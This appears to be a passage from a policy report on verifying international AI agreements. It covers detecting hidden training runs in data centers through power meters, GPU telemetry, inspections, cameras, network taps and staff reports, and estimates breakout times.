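A day has 288 five-minute periods, so a false-alarm rate of 1% per period would mean about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combine the evidence from many periods, and their method produced only three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days of serving.

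Of the eight ways of disguising a run that were tested, only making the training steps extremely irregular worked well. The best version hid training in 73% of the five-minute periods, but the combined test still detected 87% of such runs within a day. The irregular steps also made learning less efficient: in an experiment with a very small model, the disguised run needed 93% more computation to reach the same result. If that held for large models, a 90-day run would take about 174 days, and the disguise would add more to breakout time than most conversions do.

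Energy storage is a more serious problem, because a large enough battery could flatten the load without slowing the training. Kimpson and colleagues did not simulate this, but they suggest placing a second meter between the battery and the chips, or on the battery itself, because it has to charge and discharge in time with the training steps. For racks with built-in storage, the meter would have to go inside the rack.

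The rhythms tested in the simulation may also be too fast. It covered training with about one step every 0.7 to 2 seconds, and the program searched frequencies from 0.3 to 1.7 Hz. The six-second steps of Llama 3.1 405B and the five-second steps at xAI fall below that range, at 0.16 and 0.2 Hz. Faster patterns within each step might still reveal such runs, and the program could search lower frequencies if it used longer stretches of data.

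Training that communicates less would be harder to detect in this way. If an operator used DiLoCo to get around an interconnect limit across 780 pods, the pods would drift out of step and their power swings would mostly cancel. The combined swing would be roughly 28 (√780) times that of one pod instead of 780 times, so the signal at the meter would be about 28 times smaller than in an ordinary run. Reinforcement learning would also be harder to detect, because most of it is serving work.

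Some permitted work could also set off the alarm. A pool of servers that only reads prompts, like DeepSeek's, may repeat the same cycle under steady demand, and a large batch of evaluations may do so too. Inspectors would have to follow up an alarm with questions or a visit.

A meter could still give some warning before the main run begins. A newly connected network needs test jobs, and these produce the same kind of power swings. Jobs as small as Imbue's first ones would barely show at a site with 100,000 GPUs, but tests of a whole hall would be much larger. In the simulations, the program found every run that made up at least a fifth of the AI load, so it might detect a test that used one hall out of four.

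### Measurements closer to the chips

Measurements of individual GPUs are more informative. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) trained a program to recognize AI training from nine readings that Nvidia GPUs already report, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed, sampled once a second. Their data came from 1,404 runs of training, serving and other work on nine GPU models, totaling about 117 GPU-hours.

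In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one H200 GPU and took 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used a similar probe but taught a program to recognize the operator's declared work and flag anything else, rather than to recognize training.

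| Study | Result | When it gets worse |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 98.2% accuracy | 43 to 87% on the hardest disguised runs of a kind the program had not seen |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 97% accuracy on models the program had not seen | 48 to 88% on one kind of disguised training, or at least 98% with an added rule |
| Kimpson | Flags at least 99.9% of five-second periods with training | Recordings of the declared work are incomplete or include hidden training |

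In Rahman and Tajdari's tests, the hardest runs to detect used a single GPU and were disguised by an operator who had studied how the program worked. The program caught at least 99.6% of disguised runs on several GPUs, partly because the GPUs had to exchange so much data. That is encouraging because any large run needs many GPUs, but the tests used no more than eight.

The readings pass through software the operator controls, so an operator could replay readings from a day of ordinary serving while the chips trained a model. Rahman and Tajdari say that a usable system would need protected counters, signed transmissions and a check that nobody had replaced the monitoring program. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) studies timing and memory tests for when inspectors can trust neither the server nor the GPU.

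An external probe avoids this problem, but inspectors have to install and guard it. Kimpson's method also depends on reference recordings that are complete and free of training. When he left idle time out of them, the monitor raised an alarm for nearly all of the GPU's idle time, which would at least alert inspectors to the mistake. When the recordings included some training, the monitor could fail to raise any alarm during hidden training.

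None of these studies covered a working fleet, where even a low error rate would produce many false alarms. Rahman and Tajdari's program misclassified about 3% of other work as training, and at that rate it would flag about 3,000 GPUs in a serving fleet of 100,000. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work on one GPU, so 100,000 GPUs would raise over 11,000 an hour at the same rate. Inspectors would have to ignore isolated alarms and look for thousands of GPUs setting them off together, as a large training run should.

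Inspectors could not replace these methods with a measurement of total energy use. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) shows that power readings alone put only a loose limit on how much hidden computation a chip has done, because the energy needed per operation varies widely.

### Hidden sites and declared sites

Koopmanschap and Barten treat finding hidden data centers and monitoring declared ones as separate problems. They consider satellites reliable for finding sites above about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100s, if nobody is trying to conceal them. Their evidence is mainly one image-recognition program, which found every site above that size in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Inspectors usually already know about the site of a converted serving fleet, so being able to find sites does little to reveal the conversion.

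They have less confidence in monitoring power through utility records. A steady load of 10 MW could also belong to a smelter or a cryptocurrency mine, the utility has to cooperate, and an operator can generate its own electricity. At a declared site, inspectors could avoid these problems by putting their own meter on the cables that feed the computer halls, downstream of any generators. Large generators, such as xAI's turbines in Memphis, are also hard to hide from the air.

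For declared sites, Koopmanschap and Barten rely on inspectors, cameras and measurements of power and network traffic near the chips. They note that the heavy traffic of training stays on the internal network, so nobody can measure it from outside. All of these methods require the host government to keep letting inspectors in. If it expelled them and disconnected their meters, that would itself be a warning, but satellites could then show little more than whether the site was expanding.

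## What an inspector inside the building could notice

Inspectors inside the building can see the switches, cables and ports that a satellite cannot. If an operator secretly connected 8,192 GPUs together for training in a serving fleet of 100,000, an inspector who looked at the back of 54 randomly chosen servers would have a 99% chance of finding at least one forbidden cable. But if the fleet already had a scale-out network and the operator only started a training program, the inspector would see nothing unusual. Visits therefore work best for detecting slow conversions, and cameras or devices that record network traffic are needed to detect fast ones.

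### What each step leaves behind

The table follows the conversion of a 100,000-GPU fleet that starts with no scale-out network. It uses the earlier estimates for a crew of 200 technicians with the parts on site. No one seems to have tested whether inspectors would notice such a conversion, so the last column is a judgment.

| Step | What changes in the building | How long the work is visible | What could reveal it |
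|---|---|---|---|
| Obtain the parts | Up to 3,900 switches and 350,000 transceivers arrive | Weeks of deliveries, then as long as the parts are in storage | Delivery records, checks at the gate, counts in storerooms |
| Install the switches | Up to 490 new racks; technicians open servers to add network cards | About 2 weeks; the racks stay | Cameras, switch counts, almost any visit |
| Run the links | Up to 300,000 new cables | 1 to 4 weeks; the cables stay | Cameras, seals on ports, checks of sample servers |
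| Set the topology | Cable ends move to other ports; new routing instructions leave nothing to see | Hours to days for the cables | Comparison with a declared cable map, configuration records |
| Change the software | Nothing to see | Minutes to hours | Configuration records, network taps, power meters, staff |
| Test and repair | Technicians clean and swap transceivers; the test traffic leaves nothing to see | 1 to 2 weeks or more | Cameras, network taps, power meters |

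Faster conversions skip the steps an inspector could see. A fleet like DeepSeek's needs only software changes, and a TPU pod changes its network topology with mirrors inside closed switches.

Configuration records cover some of the steps an inspector cannot see, but the operator keeps the records and can edit them. The records are more useful when inspectors can compare them with evidence the operator does not control, such as the inspectors' own photographs of the cabling.

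### What current proposals ask for

Most detailed proposals for AI agreements rely on access to the building. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven include on-site inspectors, six include challenge inspections (which inspectors can demand when they suspect a violation), and five include tamper-proof cameras.

Under Scher and Thiergart's plan, countries declare their data centers and the chips in them, and inspectors check a random sample against the list. The inspectors would probably install their own cameras to watch the chips. Both sides would also monitor everything that passes through the gates, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to do at missile plants under the START treaty. For an interconnect limit, Scher and Thiergart would also put each pod in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. Without one, a hidden transmitter as fast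 as a 5G phone could send 500 Mb/s (62.5 MB/s), almost five times what they estimate low-communication training needs.

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. It would move AI chips into monitored facilities and use challenge inspections, among other methods, to find undeclared chips.

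Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six layers of verification, each meant to work even if the others fail:

- security features built into the chips
- taps on the network between chips
- sensors such as power meters
- whistleblower programs
- interviews with staff
- the work of national intelligence agencies

The last three could start soonest. Baker and colleagues expect that operators could get around the first three until researchers have done much more development and testing.

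Plan A, a 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describes a deal between the US and China. Both countries would send chips only to licensed customers and help audit them, according to *Introducing Plan A*. Serving sites would lose their scale-out networks entirely. Inspectors would limit and record the remaining traffic and rerun a sample of the work to check that it was serving.

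Visits need the least preparation of these measures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, but notes that it takes a lot of labor and cannot be continuous.

### Checking a sample of servers

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how a check on exported chips could work, which is the nearest existing model for this kind of inspection. Before the visit, the company sends a rack map, a list of serial numbers and the names of the staff who will meet the inspectors. The inspectors then check a random sample of chips, photograph them and report any differences from the list. To detect a conversion, the inspectors would also need a list of switches and a map of the permitted cables.

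The sample can be small. If a share f of the servers have forbidden cables and the inspector checks n servers at random, the chance of missing every server with forbidden cables is (1 − f)ⁿ. The table shows how many of the fleet's 12,500 servers an inspector has to check for a 99% chance of finding at least one such server.

| GPUs secretly connected | Share of servers | Servers to check |
|---|---|---|
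| 1,600 | 1.6% | 286 |
| 8,192 | 8.2% | 54 |
| 25,000 (one hall of four) | 25% | 17 |

At five minutes per server, checking 54 servers would take four and a half hours. The check only works if the inspector picks the servers and reaches them before anyone can pull the cables out. Pulling a cable takes perhaps ten seconds, so 20 people could disconnect 8,192 GPUs in a little over an hour. An operator with a day's notice could pass the inspection and plug the cables back in afterwards, but this would interrupt the training run.

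Seals on the unused ports would make this harder, because a seal broken to connect a cable stays broken after the cable is removed. But a capable government may learn to copy or reopen seals. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a draft design for verification between rival states, assumes that cameras, sensors or guards will protect the equipment in addition to seals.

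Inspectors also have to check that the equipment is real. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with Supermicro with conspiring to smuggle AI servers to China. Avellar and Grunewald report that the alleged scheme included showing inspectors non-working replicas with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, while the real servers were already in China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm.

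An operator that had to remove and store its scale-out network could use the same trick, putting dummy switches in the locked storeroom while the real ones connected GPUs in another hall. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors test whether equipment works and check the labels for signs of tampering. For stored switches, testing would mean turning on a random sample.

### How often inspectors would have to visit

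Suppose visits come at random times at an average rate r, and any visit during the work exposes it. If the work lasts for a time t, the chance that no visit occurs during it is exp(−rt), so the chance of catching it is 1 − exp(−rt). The table applies this formula to the earlier time estimates, counting a month as 30 days.

| Work | Duration | Monthly visits | Weekly visits | Daily visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
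| Move 780 bandwidth switches to fast | 3 hours | 0.4% | 2% | 12% |
| Plug in 100,000 cables, crew of 100 | 33 hours | 5% | 18% | 75% |
| Plug in 100,000 cables, crew of 28 | 5 days | 15% | 51% | 99% |
| Install the network in one hall | 10 days | 28% | 76% | over 99% |
| Install the leanest network for 100,000 GPUs | 19 days | 47% | 93% | over 99% |
| Install the full network for 100,000 GPUs | 39 days | 73% | over 99% | over 99% |

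To have a 95% chance of catching the work, an inspector needs to visit, on average, about three times over its duration. That means a visit about every six days for the 19-day installation, every 40 hours for five days of recabling, and every hour for the bandwidth switches. The operator can also lower the chance of being caught by hiring more people to finish sooner, as with the two cabling crews.

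Assuming that every visit exposes the work is generous. If an inspector has only a 50% chance of noticing it, the effective rate of visits halves, and the chance of detecting the 19-day installation with monthly visits falls from 47% to 27%.

In another way, the table is too pessimistic, because it counts only visits during the work, and the cables have to stay in place until the training run ends. Five days of recabling followed by a 90-day run would leave evidence for 95 days, and with monthly visits there would be a 96% chance of at least one in that period. But the first visit would come, on average, 30 days after the work began, when the run was already well under way.

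Visits should also be hard to predict. If inspectors always came on the first of the month, an operator could start a 19-day installation on the second and finish before they returned. The new racks would still be there, but the operator would have had time to invent an explanation for them.

### What cameras change

Continuous cameras record even short jobs. Weekly visits would catch someone moving the bandwidth switches only 2% of the time, but a camera pointed at the switches would record it every time. Inspectors should then notice within about a day if they or a program review the recordings daily.

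Arms inspectors have used cameras in this way before. Avellar and Grunewald cite the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitors nuclear material with cameras housed in containers designed to reveal tampering. In Iraq, a United Nations commission installed remote-controlled cameras at test stands for missile engines.

The cameras would also record ordinary repairs, so inspectors need to know how much activity is normal. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 GPUs in which operators replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, a fleet of 100,000 would need slightly more than one replacement a day. Technicians also make other repairs, but a crew of 100 plugging in cables around the clock should still stand out. An operator who tried to hide the work among routine repairs by adding ten cables a day would need more than two years to connect 8,192 GPUs.

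Faking the video is a bigger risk. An operator could replace a live feed with an AI-generated view of a quiet hall. Avellar and Grunewald suggest several defenses:

- Each camera holds a cryptographic certificate that identifies it as the source of the video.
- Every camera is in view of another, so that tampering with one appears on the other.
- Inspectors control the encryption and ask staff to do unexpected things on screen, such as holding up a code.
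- Laser scanners track movement around the equipment, so the operator would have to fake two kinds of data at once.

These defenses make faking harder but not impossible. Data centers also can't buy IAEA-grade cameras. Avellar and Grunewald rate remote video as less effective than visits. Video and visits work well together because a visiting inspector can check that the hall matches its video.

Cameras and visits can also fail if they cover only the places the operator has declared. The IAEA's early inspections concentrated on declared facilities and missed Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program. In a data center, inspectors who watched the GPU halls but never entered the neighboring rooms could miss the upper tiers of a new network.

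### What network taps would catch

A network tap copies or intercepts the data on a cable, so it can detect activity that isn't visible. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing taps on every link between a data center and the outside world. The equipment computes a hash of each piece of data, a short code that would change if the data did. Inspectors receive only the hashes, and the operator keeps the data. Later, the inspectors pick hashes at random, and the operator has to provide the matching data to a secure facility that checks it.

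Checking records uses the same sampling formula as checking servers. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one. The number of checks needed does not depend on how much data the site handles.

However, these taps are in the wrong place to catch a conversion early, because training traffic stays inside the building. Cankaya and colleagues say that their device prevents an operator from sending out the results of hidden work, but not from doing it. An operator who used a new model to answer users might be caught only after training had finished. The taps could record training text on its way in, but all the text for DeepSeek-V3 would fit on three of DeepSeek's storage drives, which a technician could carry in a bag. The checks at the gate would therefore have to include small storage devices.

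Taps on the links between pods would be better placed, because they would record gradients as soon as the pods began to exchange them. Cankaya and colleagues plan to describe such taps in later work. So far they have published a design for taps on the outside links but no test of it.

Plan A proposes rerunning recorded work, which can confirm that a program produced a certain output. Inspectors would still need a way to decide whether that program was training a model. An approved list of models and serving programs would help, but a company would need new approval whenever it changed its software.

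Plan A would also wipe each rack's memory regularly, so that hidden training could not build up results there. In Amodo's first test of this idea, wiping one rack took about 24 hours and seems to have left more than 100 TB untouched. A serving company could not accept a day's interruption very often, though moving the drives out of the racks might solve much of the problem.

### Who would have to keep the secret

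The staff are another source of warning. If each of 200 technicians independently had a 1% chance of reporting a forbidden installation, the chance that at least one would report it would be 87%. Under the same assumption, the chance would be 7% for a software conversion carried out by seven people, about as many as worked on xAI's training system in 2024.

In practice, one technician's chance of reporting a violation is not independent of another's. A government could choose a loyal crew, and a technician might not know that a cable was forbidden. Baker and colleagues say that the value of whistleblower programs depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are. If every hall had a notice showing which ports must stay empty, technicians would at least know what to report. Inspectors could also interview technicians separately about recent work and compare their answers with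 the camera recordings.

### Secrecy and cost

The main objection to this access is that inspectors might steal secrets. MIRI's draft treaty lists leaks of sensitive information among its own drawbacks. The risk is fairly small for an interconnect limit, which inspectors can check by looking at cables and switches. To reduce the risk further, the system overview adds sensors that send only an alarm and inspection teams whose members have different backgrounds and watch one another.

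Rerunning work is more sensitive because the inspectors' computer has to handle the operator's model and users' requests. A strict limit on that computer's outgoing data would protect the model, since copying a trillion one-byte parameters at 1 kb/s would take about 250 years. But a valuable algorithm or a private conversation can be short enough to leak in seconds or minutes.

Military sites are the hardest case. Barnett (2026) warns in *The Closing Window* that states may refuse to admit inspectors, while their rivals may suspect that the sites hide AI chips. If nobody trusts the monitoring, Barnett's last resort is to turn the chips off and let inspectors confirm that the chips have no power. A shutdown is easy to verify, but it gives up all the benefits of serving models.

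Cost is a weaker objection for large sites. A weekly visit that takes two inspectors two days each, including travel, adds up to 208 working days a year, about one full-time job per site. Avellar and Grunewald consider on-site inspections too expensive for routine use in export control, but BIS has a small budget and has to track chips around the world. An agreement that concentrated chips in large data centers would need far fewer trips.

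Equipment would cost more than visits. The target in the system overview is a total below 10% of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1%. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing Plan A, give single-digit billions of dollars for the initial hardware and perhaps 0.1 to 1% of the cost of each new data center. If 100,000 GPUs and their servers cost $4 billion, which is a guess, 1% would be $40 million, enough to pay 40 full-time inspectors $200,000 a year each for five years.

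### How long training runs last

Inspectors have until the end of the training run to notice a conversion, so the length of the run matters too. The leading AI companies do not seem to have published run lengths for their 2025 and 2026 models. Baker and colleagues define large-scale computing as the use of thousands of chips for "multiple months". Training on DeepSeek-V3's 14.8 trillion tokens at Llama 3.1 405B's pace would take a similarly long time, 66 days.

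MIRI's draft treaty gives the training computation for two models from 2025 as about 4 × 10²⁴ operations for DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. At the 400 trillion operations a second per GPU assumed earlier, 2,048 H100s would take 57 days to train DeepSeek-R1 and 71 days to train gpt-oss-120B.

A larger fleet could finish much sooner. The table divides the computation by the fleet's speed, using Lucid Computing's assumption for GB200s, under which each is about ten times as fast as an H100. The bottom row is the computation that 100,000 H100s can do in 90 days, about 14 times GPT-4's training computation.

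| Training computation | 8,192 H100s | 25,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s | 100,000 GB200s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ (limit in MIRI's draft) | 3.5 days | 1.2 days | 7 hours | 42 minutes |
| 5 × 10²⁴ (gpt-oss-120B) | 18 days | 6 days | 35 hours | 3.5 hours |
| 2.15 × 10²⁵ (GPT-4) | 76 days | 25 days | 6 days | 15 hours |
| 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 3 years | 1 year | 90 days | 9 days |

The shortest times are unrealistic because training steps must run one after another. At Llama's 16 million tokens per step, 14.8 trillion tokens take 925,000 steps. Even at one second per step, that is almost 11 days, no matter how many chips the operator has. A model like DeepSeek-V3 would reach 10²⁴ operations after about 4 trillion tokens, or about three days at the same pace. Processing more text per step would reduce the number of steps, but beyond a certain point the model learns less from each token.

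### Breakout time

The next table adds three possible run lengths to three conversion times. The first conversion needs only software. In the second, the operator reconnects cables or removes limiters, then tests the links. In the third, the operator installs a new network for 100,000 GPUs from parts already on site.

| Conversion time | 3-day run | 25-day run | 90-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 4 days | 26 days | 91 days |
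| 2 weeks | 17 days | 39 days | 104 days |
| 9 weeks | 66 days | 88 days | 153 days |

The run gives more warning than the conversion only if it lasts longer. The 90-day run does in every row, but the 25-day run is shorter than the nine-week conversion, and the 3-day run is longer than only the software change.

A larger fleet finishes the training run sooner but takes longer to connect. Suppose the operator wants to match GPT-4's training computation, a crew of 200 installs the full network design at the earlier rate, and testing then takes two weeks regardless of the network's size.

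| H100s connected | Installation | Testing | Run | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 10 days | 14 days | 25 days | 49 days |
| 40,000 | 16 days | 14 days | 16 days | 46 days |
| 100,000 | 39 days | 14 days | 6 days | 59 days |

An operator in a hurry would therefore connect only part of the fleet. But if the network is already in place, the operator can use all 100,000 GPUs at once and finish in about a week, or closer to two if the number of training steps limits the speed.

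Warning time is the part of the breakout time that remains when someone notices the conversion. Suppose the operator spends two weeks reconnecting cables and then trains for 90 days. Inspectors who review camera recordings daily would have about 103 days of warning. With monthly visits and no cameras, they would have about 74 days on average.

Cameras and ordinary visits would give no warning of a software conversion followed by the same 90-day run, even though the breakout time is 91 days. Inspectors would need a tap between the pods, a power meter that can detect training, or a staff member willing to talk. If one of these raised the alarm within a day of the start of training, inspectors would have almost 90 days to respond. With a three-day run, they would have about two days to confirm the alarm and get the power cut off.
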